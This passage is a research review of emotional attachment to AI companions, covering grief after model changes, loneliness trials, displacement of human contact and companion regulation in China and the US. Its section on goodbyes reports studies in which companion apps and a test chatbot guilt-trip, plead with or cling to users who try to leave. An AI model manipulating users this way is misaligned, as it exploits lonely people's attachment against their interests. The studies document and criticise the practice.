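In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the models behind ChatGPT, including the popular GPT-4o, with GPT-5. Many users found the new model colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which De Freitas's team compared their reaction with that of Replika users. The team examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

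| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products described the chatbot as "gone" or as having turned into someone else. The stronger reaction on the Replika forum fits its focus on intimate relationships, but it may have other causes. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, whereas Luka gave no notice, and a refusal in the middle of a love scene may hurt more than a cooler tone. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that negative posts about Replika rose from about 25% to 38%, an increase similar to ChatGPT's.

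The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 27% showed emotional attachment, with users giving the model a name or calling it a friend. The analysis identified being forced to switch models, more than attachment alone, as the main reason for the protest.

OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it for good on 13 February 2026. Users had about two weeks' notice, but The Guardian found many of them mourning as the date approached. Notice evidently doesn't prevent grief, but it gives people time to say goodbye or save their conversations.

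Reddit users are not typical of chatbot users, and a word such as "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. De Freitas told Boles that the people who reacted most strongly may have had fewer friends offline. That makes the findings a weaker guide to the average user, but perhaps a better one to isolated users.

### Mourning a companion and mourning a pet

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things in their lives no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47), app, car, voice assistant or game character. Only a pet scored higher (75). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing their Replika, so mourning seems to mean more to them than disappointment.

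The list contained no people, so the result places Replika close to a pet but doesn't show how it compares with a husband or a sister. Participants were also predicting their feelings, which people often do badly. The researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with help from its chief executive, so devoted users were probably overrepresented.

The researchers think people mourn because they feel the original companion no longer exists. In one experiment, 320 users of various companion apps read about an imaginary update. When the update made their companion cold and uninterested in them, they rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, but only 39 if they could return to the old version. When the update changed nothing, offering the old version raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

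Changes that an engineer might regard as upgrades can also cause a sense of loss. In another experiment, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when its new abilities allowed it to be in love with more than 600 other users at the same time.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a wider study of 30 occasions when companion apps changed or failed. Posts expressing anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when users lacked support during the change. This is a correlation, but it suggests that how a company ends or alters a companion matters as well as the loss itself. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending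 for its companions.

### Companions that object when users leave

Companies can also use attachment to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps responded to goodbyes. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times with each app and classified the replies.

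Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and is owned by a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies. A company can evidently build a companion that lets users leave without manipulating them.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Replies implying that the companion would suffer made up about 21% of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all replies from the five apps. At that rate, someone who says goodbye every night would get such a reply about twice a month.

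To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply to the goodbye depended on each person's randomly assigned group.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
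| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that it is too early to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the friendly goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect when Jessie said it had one more thing to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative group, but enjoyment explained none of them. Many people answered out of politeness. Of those who wrote back after Jessie's plea, 54% were courteous, and some reassured it before they left.

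### Does a needy companion exploit the wish to give care?

In his 2026 paper, De Freitas suggests why such pleas might work. People have separate motives for seeking comfort and for giving it. A companion appeals to the first by listening well and to the second by begging its user to stay. A user who then leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas calls this the capture of the caregiving system.

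He suggests this could also lead people to replace human contact, because they give the machine care they might have given to other people. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to look after. The Singaporean widow who kept LOVOT company in the evenings fits this description, although LOVOT never begged her to stay. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* notes that some chatbots appear to need daily visits, which can make users feel obliged to look after them.

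The experiment with Jessie gives this account little support. The plea kept people for less time than any other manipulative reply, and guilt did not explain the effect of any of these replies. Needy language can also drive people away. When 1,137 other participants read such an exchange, those who saw the plea rated their intention to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for those who saw a neutral goodbye.

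However, Jessie's users had known it for only 15 minutes, and few people feel guilty about leaving a stranger. A woman who has talked to the same companion every night for two years might respond differently. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on people who are more attached, and that people who feel responsible for a companion will be more likely to let it replace human contact. Researchers could test both predictions by following new users for several months. The audit shows that companies' apps make such pleas, but it does not show that people keep talking because they want to give care.

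### Does a companion help people to explore?

Of the four signs of attachment, exploring best distinguishes a helpful bond from a confining one. A widow who joins a choir because she can tell her companion about it afterwards has gained more than comfort. De Freitas considers the evidence for exploring the most tentative. He cites a six-week study in which college students who used a well-being companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who did not. Some teenagers also say they use companions to practise talking to people.

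The students without the companion received nothing in its place, so a diary, an exercise class or a weekly phone call might have helped as much. De Freitas observes that researchers rarely compare companions with other kinds of support when measuring effects on the rest of people's lives. College students also have other people around them, while a prisoner in solitary confinement could feel ready to explore and have nowhere to go.

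### Losing a companion in isolation

Replika's users could open Reddit and find thousands of people with the same loss, as well as moderators who posted hotline numbers. They also protested together, and Luka gave many of them their old companions back within two months. A prisoner whose chatbot disappears because the state has changed its tablet supplier has no such forum, and may not learn why it has gone. Other prisoners might mock him if he told them. No study seems to have followed isolated people through such a loss, but it would probably hurt them more than it hurt Replika's users.

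The technician at Concordia could tell a colleague, but might be too embarrassed to admit to grieving for software. There would be few other sources of comfort, and it might be the middle of the Antarctic winter. The widow may have a daughter to tell, but if the daughter laughs, the widow will probably not mention it again. In each case, the person may have lost the companion they would have turned to about such a loss.

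Attachment to an AI is not necessarily harmful. De Freitas told Boles that it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. Someone can look forward to a nightly conversation, miss it when the network fails and still be well. The amount of use is a poor guide to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people who use an assistant equally often may depend on it to very different degrees.

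Dolan describes use as problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or keep using it despite harm. The technician might mean to talk for ten minutes but repeatedly stay up until four. The widow might stop going to choir because she doesn't like to leave the companion alone. A prisoner might spend the money for his calls home on a chatbot. Another warning sign would be distress that doesn't ease after a companion changes or disappears, particularly if the person stops eating or sleeping, or talks of suicide.

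Some of these signs are hard to see in isolation. Colleagues at Concordia or members of a choir can notice when someone stops coming to dinner or rehearsal. A man alone in a cell has no company to neglect, so he might depend completely on a chatbot without visibly giving anything up. Nobody could find out whether he would turn down a visit unless the prison offered him one.

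## Studies of whether chatbots displace human contact

Most research on whether chatbots displace human contact has followed students and people recruited online who, unlike people in prolonged isolation, can usually see others if they want to. In short experiments, chatbots made people feel better for a while but did little to reduce their loneliness over two or three weeks. In year-long surveys, heavier users tended to be slightly lonelier or to spend slightly less time with others, but these surveys can't show that chatbots were the cause.

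### The displacement hypothesis

According to the social displacement hypothesis, people take some of the time and attention they give to a technology from their time with other people, and are worse off as a result. Robert Kraut and colleagues raised this worry about the internet in 1998. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Kraut also worked on, applies the hypothesis to AI companions. To confirm it, researchers have to show both that using a chatbot reduces human contact and that the lost contact does harm.

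Even ten minutes a day with a chatbot might reduce human contact, by satisfying people's wish for company or by making other people seem like hard work in comparison. Either effect could lead someone to skip a whole evening out after a short chat. Zhang and colleagues add that the people around a user lose company too. That loss would matter more in a crew of 12 than in a city.

People were talking less before chatbots became good at conversation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded snippets of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, or 28% in total. If that decline has continued, researchers who follow chatbot users for a year may find them talking less to other people even if chatbots have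 no effect.

### Relief that doesn't build up

Several experiments have included a comparison group without chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness immediately before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. It also helped more than participants had predicted. Asking about loneliness beforehand might have influenced the later answers, so in another experiment the researchers asked only afterwards, and again found a benefit.

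Researchers compared an AI companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. People's relief depended mainly on whether they felt heard, and less on how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

In a seven-day experiment, the companion reduced loneliness throughout the week, but De Freitas acknowledged in 2026 that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions". A technician at Concordia might feel better after each evening's conversation but be just as lonely the next day. The conversations could still be worth having, especially on a bad night.

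Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another new student, some chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person were significantly less lonely afterwards.

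404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner and by about 2% in each of the other groups. For someone who started at 45 on the full UCLA scale, those falls would be about 4 points and 1 point.

The students did report fewer negative feelings after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just after a conversation, while the UBC team repeated the loneliness questionnaire on day 15. A chatbot can briefly improve someone's mood without changing how they feel about their relationships in general.

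### Why human partners did better than the chatbot

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain its poor result. The amount of conversation doesn't explain it either, because students sent between eight and ten messages a day whether they were writing to Sam or to another student.

Li thinks the students benefited from being able to support somebody else. They were more likely to return a person's understanding and care than the chatbot's, and Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This explanation is plausible and fits the pleasure that the women in Singapore took in looking after a robot. But the researchers didn't vary how much support students could give, so the experiment doesn't test it.

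The human partners also had another advantage. The paired students met in person at the start of the study, according to Metko's summary in the newsletter BrainPost, so they were not quite strangers and might run into each other again. De Freitas makes the same criticism and adds that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the comparison was unfair to companions that do. He has a stake in the argument, since his own experiments were more favourable to chatbots, but both points are reasonable. He also suggests that a human partner can introduce you to other people.

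A fairer test would keep some pairs from meeting, give the chatbot a working memory, and use a better model. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models converse much better, but that may not help if students mainly valued having a real person to write to.

Students could keep using the chat rooms for a week after the study. According to Metko, more than twice as many kept chatting with a human partner as with Sam, so the human pairing may have led to some continuing contact. For a lonely person, continuing contact could matter more than a difference of a few points on a questionnaire.

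### Do chatbots reduce the wish for company?

One worry about ElliQ was that it might reduce users' loneliness and, with it, their urge to seek people out. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found some evidence against this. They randomly assigned 183 American adults recruited online to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

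People who talked to Replika wanted company more than those who played word games. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for company averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14, but there was no significant difference by day 21. The questions were about wanting support, company or someone to talk to, and did not specify a human, so some participants may have been looking forward to talking to Replika.

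The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or satisfaction with their social lives. But with about 78 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.28 found for the home robot in Tokyo.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But they didn't score significantly better or worse on a questionnaire about their social lives. Users' accounts of how a companion chatbot has affected their relationships may therefore be unreliable.

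Among participants who replied four weeks after the study, 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing. The Replika users had been told to use a companion, though, and had plenty else to do. People who seek one out, or who have few other ways to pass the time, may be more likely to continue.

Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study of 149 people. Those who used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it, but they also came to like spending time with other people more.

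Chatbots can lead people towards human contact. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A widow could use an assistant to prepare before ringing a daughter she has quarrelled with.

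### Why heavier users fare worse

The most worrying findings concern people who use chatbots a lot. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether participants discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

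None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

That finding is only a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT but let them choose how long to talk. Someone whose best friend has just moved away may feel lonelier, go out less and spend more time with a chatbot as a result. The links were also small. Participants averaged only a little over five minutes a day, so the chatbot could have displaced little time with friends.

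Over the four weeks of the trial, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because all of them used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without a chatbot.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, investigated whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 people completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions.

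People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both associations were small and about equal in size. He warned against calling them a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use.

The researchers asked about some of those changes, including breakups and moves, and found that major life events did not predict more chatbot use. But they could have missed slower changes. A person gradually becoming depressed might turn to a chatbot in March and feel cut off from everyone by July, even if the chatbot had done no harm.

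The result also depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. They measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. According to Dunn, this is because the broader measure captures a stable view of oneself, which a chatbot would be slow to change. It's also possible that chatbot use doesn't increase isolation and that the result for the single question was a fluke. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

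Folk thinks the findings are consistent with people talking to an AI instead of a person. But both measures cover only how connected people feel. To detect displacement, researchers would have to record how much time people spend with others.

### Time in person among Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play everything from fictional characters to romantic partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. In the second survey, they asked how much time participants had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week.

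The researchers measured chatbot use mainly by interaction intensity, which combines the time people spend chatting with their answers to questions such as whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots. This measure therefore reflects attachment as well as use. The researchers also recorded whether people treated the chatbots as companions and how readily people confided in them.

The table shows how each of these was linked to well-being, an average of six questions about life satisfaction, moods, loneliness, belonging and support.

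| Chatbot use at follow-up | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Indirect link through time in person | Remaining direct link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. In the first row, people whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with well-being that was 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

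−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

This difference is very small. The spread of answers to the six questions implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the seven-point well-being scale. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would therefore score about 0.03 points lower through lost time in person, and a user two standard deviations above average would score about 0.07 points lower. Nobody would notice that in their own life, although it could add up across millions of users. Being male was more strongly linked to spending less time with others (−0.22) than heavy chatbot use was.

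Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. For interaction intensity, the indirect link through in-person contact was 0.024, less than a third of the total of about 0.08. The remaining direct link was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, the direct link was significant, and time in person accounted for only about a sixth of the total.

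Even the small indirect link may not be an effect of chatbots, because the researchers measured use, time with others and final well-being in the same survey. Heavy use may have kept people at home, people with fewer friends to see may have turned to chatbots for company, or night shifts may have led to both heavy use and less time with others. Similarly, seeing people may make someone happier, or unhappy people may go out less.

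The study accounted for people's well-being a year earlier, but it had no earlier record of how much time they spent with others. If one user had cut her time with friends from three hours a day to one, and another had always spent one hour a day with friends, both would give the same answer at follow-up, so the study can't show which of them lost contact.

People's chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and chatbot use at that later point. This weakens the case that chatbots did lasting harm but doesn't refute it, since people who used them heavily at the start tended to continue.

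### Who was missing after a year

Only 37% of the original participants took part in the follow-up. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, so they hadn't necessarily lost interest in the study. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so happy heavy users were probably among the most likely to be missing. The study makes heavy use look worse than it is if those users stayed happy, and better than it is if their well-being fell.

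Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by using the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then accounting for that chance in their analysis. This can help if the people who left otherwise resembled those who stayed, but it can't recover what happened during the year to those who left.

A quarter of the participants who returned (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots. The main analysis counted their use as zero, and excluding them hardly changed the link between chatbot use and time spent with people in person. People may stop using a companion chatbot because it disappointed them or because they made new friends, so their reasons would be useful evidence about displacement.

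### People with little contact to displace

These findings don't transfer easily to isolated people, whose contact with others differs in amount and kind. A homebound widow who sees almost nobody has little in-person time to lose. The lowest answer option in the Character.AI survey was less than ten minutes a day, which she might have chosen before she ever used a chatbot, so the survey might not have detected a decline. The question also left out telephone calls, so it would not have shown whether she had stopped ringing her sister, the most likely form of displacement in her case.

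But each contact she loses may matter more. Dropping from two visits a week to one is probably worse than dropping from twenty to nineteen. Suppose that, among people like her, the link between chatbot use and contact were half as strong as in the survey, and the link between contact and well-being were three times as strong. The indirect link would then be −0.085 × 0.42, or about −0.036, which is 50% stronger than the original. These figures are invented, but they show why having little contact to lose doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will do little harm.

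Unlike the technician at Concordia, the Character.AI users could choose whom to spend time with. The technician has plenty of company, but in the crew that researchers followed there, more contact went with more conflict, so more contact may not go with greater well-being.

All the studies in this section looked at whether users replace human contact with chatbots. None would detect a provider of human contact replacing it with chatbots, so they are a poor guide to solitary confinement, where the prison decides how much contact is possible.

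Dunn thinks AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, even though Sam did little for students. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food. She told the Association for Psychological Science that research on severely lonely people is urgently needed, because chatbots may help them or isolate them further.

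Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes another survey from the same laboratory as the Character.AI study. Users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. But the survey questioned people only once, and people in distress are more likely to seek support in the first place.

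The UBC trial also suggests that isolated people could text another person more often than one might expect, since the two don't need to be free at the same time. Even on a simulated Mars mission, a crew member could exchange several messages a day with someone outside. The two could meet in person before the mission, as the students did. A homebound person could also text a partner if somebody organised the pairing, and a prisoner could if the prison allowed it. People who can't have visits or live conversations may therefore still have company other than a chatbot.

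### The missing comparison

The studies divide according to whether chance decided who had a chatbot.

| Study | Length | Did chance decide who had a chatbot? | What it recorded about people's social lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session to 7 days | Yes | Loneliness |
| UBC | 14 days | Yes | Loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Yes | Loneliness, wish for company, satisfaction with relationships |
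| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | No, everyone had one | Loneliness, socialising with people |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | No | Emotional isolation, social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | No, everyone was a user at the start | Time with others in person, at follow-up only |

The studies that asked people about time with others had no comparison group without a chatbot. The experiments that did have one mainly recorded feelings. The missing study would randomly assign isolated people to have an AI assistant or go without one, and would count both groups' visits, calls and messages before the assistant arrived and for at least several months afterwards. Trials with older people living alone have come closest, but they were short, and in the Tokyo trial, which did count contacts, people wrote the robot's replies.

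A trial that included both isolated people and people with plenty of company would show whether isolation changes the assistant's effect on human contact. If the assistant reduced contact only among sociable people, surveys of ordinary users would be a poor reason to withhold it from isolated people. If it reduced contact in both groups, the loss would be worse for the isolated group.

A winter crew is too small to divide into two lasting groups, and its members would notice who had the assistant. Researchers could instead divide the crew in half and switch which half had access every fortnight through the winter. Wearable sensors could record how much time people spent together, as long as they kept the sensors on. Researchers could then compare each person's fortnights with and without the assistant, and alternating access would separate the assistant's effect from the season's. But anyone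 who had become attached to the assistant would lose it every other fortnight, so researchers would have to warn volunteers and let them drop out.

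## Rules on emotional reliance in China, the United States and at AI developers

China, New York and California all regulate AI companions, although nobody has yet run the long trials that would show how companions affect isolated people. None of the three has written rules for polar stations or isolation cells. Restrictions on the provider, such as a ban on obstructing users who want to leave, make as much sense in isolation as elsewhere. But rules that direct users to bed, a relative or friends can fail there because these may be out of reach.

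### Which services China's measures cover

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services date from 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuous emotional interaction. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, they exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction.

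The measures are less clear about a general assistant that a widow uses both for recipes and for talking about her husband. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the software detects the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and the replies follow a structured, empathetic style. Under that test, the rules could apply to the assistant when she talks about her husband but not when she asks for recipes.

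Many isolated people get their assistants from an institution, and the measures may not cover those assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises that services for internal use are probably outside the rules because they aren't offered to the public. If so, a companion that a polar institute gave only to its own winter crew would be exempt. A prison might argue that its assistant is exempt too, because prisoners aren't the public.

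### Dependence, crises and older users

China prohibits AI providers from aiming to replace social interaction or induce dependence. It also prohibits them from pandering to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships. The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, which rules out the manipulative messages that several companion apps have sent to users who say goodbye.

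If a provider notices signs of overdependence, it has to remind the user conspicuously that the replies come from AI. This seems a weak remedy, since Dorothy Elicati knows that ElliQ is a machine and Replika's users knew they were mourning an AI. The measures also require a reminder about time after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary lists this among the duties towards dependent users, but the translated text applies it to all users.

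Providers must give calming replies to users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Providers must give older people guidance on healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond quickly to their requests for help. Companionship for the elderly is also among the uses that the measures encourage, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

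The special protections go to minors and older people, so a grieving technician of 45 gets none of them. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding mental state. That would help someone already in distress but would miss a person who is isolated and not in distress, although such a person may be more likely to become attached.

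### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of the rules on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates it. The final version keeps the draft's emergency contact provision, extending it to users of all ages, but drops the ban on imitating an older user's relatives.

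| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact or guardian | Required for minors and older users | Required for users generally |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No ban |
| User announces suicide or self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | Provider must intervene, but not necessarily through a human |
| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
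| Users' emotions and dependence | Provider must assess both | Provider must identify safety risks and respond to signs of overdependence |
| Withdrawing a feature | Measures such as advance notice | Advance notice only when the service itself ends |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Without the ban on imitating relatives, a company may offer a widow a companion that talks like her dead husband. Some widows would find that comforting and others horrible, so a choice seems better than a ban, at least for people who can remember that it is an imitation. A companion that imitates a living daughter is more worrying, because it could satisfy the user's wish to call her, and the daughter would not know why the calls had stopped.

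The change to the rule on withdrawn features matters to people attached to an AI companion. In 2023, Luka removed erotic role play from Replika but kept the service running. The draft would have called for something like advance notice of such a change, but the final text has no clear equivalent.

The largest fine is trivial for a big company and applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a far more serious threat but would take the companion away from users.

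### New York and California

New York's law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice doesn't suggest taking a break. For someone like Elicati, whose exchanges with ElliQ probably last under a minute on average, the law means one reminder a day that the robot isn't a person.

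New York also requires companions to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services, such as the 988 hotline (New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025)). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Like China, New York exempts some systems that institutions run for themselves, such as those a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity (Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*).

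California's first AI companion law, SB 243, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires operators to remind users every three hours to take a break, but only users they know are minors, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* explains. Operators must also tell adults that they are talking to AI, but only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

The crisis rules protect adults too. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*, operators can't let a companion talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for suicide and self-harm. They must publish the protocol's details and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The California Legislature's *SB 243* also lets people sue if a violation injures them. The annual reports should improve the evidence on crises, but they won't show whether users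 are seeing less of their friends.

An analysis of SB 1119 for the California Legislature warned that tactics for drawing users back into conversation can deepen dependence in lonely or isolated people, but most of the new protections are for children. California's governor signed the bill on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors, requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm and makes companies legally liable if they fail to act (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Operators must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026).

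Adam's Law could affect older adults as well as minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. If a company finds age checks too expensive or intrusive, a homebound widow's AI companion may stop responding when she reaches a limit meant for teenagers. If the company does check ages, she may have to prove hers online, which could be difficult if she needed help setting up the device.

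The two countries also differ in who has to notice a problem. Singer and Sheehan contrast California's reliance on lawsuits with China's reliance on regulators. Isolated people would find it hard to sue. A prisoner may not be able to keep a copy of his own conversations, and a widow may have nobody to tell her that something is wrong. Regulators can act without a complaint, but they would have to look for such cases.

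*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) traces the difference to two views of the user. American law assumes that people can decide for themselves how close to get to a machine, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and also considers their other relationships. The American assumption is reasonable for someone who could go out instead, but less so for a prisoner whose only choice is between a chatbot and silence.

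### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has included guidance that the assistant should support people's connections to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion. Under the same guidance, the assistant should avoid language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The constitution allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled.

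Whether a user would endorse their reliance after thinking about it is a sensible test for the technician, who can compare an evening with the assistant to one with colleagues. The test is harder to apply when years of isolation have shaped a prisoner's preferences, as with the men at Pelican Bay who wanted to be left alone.

These standards are the companies' own policies, and outsiders have few figures for judging their results. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

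That definition suits people who have other relationships they could neglect. If a man in an isolation cell writes "you're the only one I talk to," he may just be describing the conditions he is held in. Software that treated the remark as a sign of unhealthy reliance would be wrong about him. It could also miss a widow who has stopped calling her sister, because the widow may never mention it.

### A break reminder during the polar night

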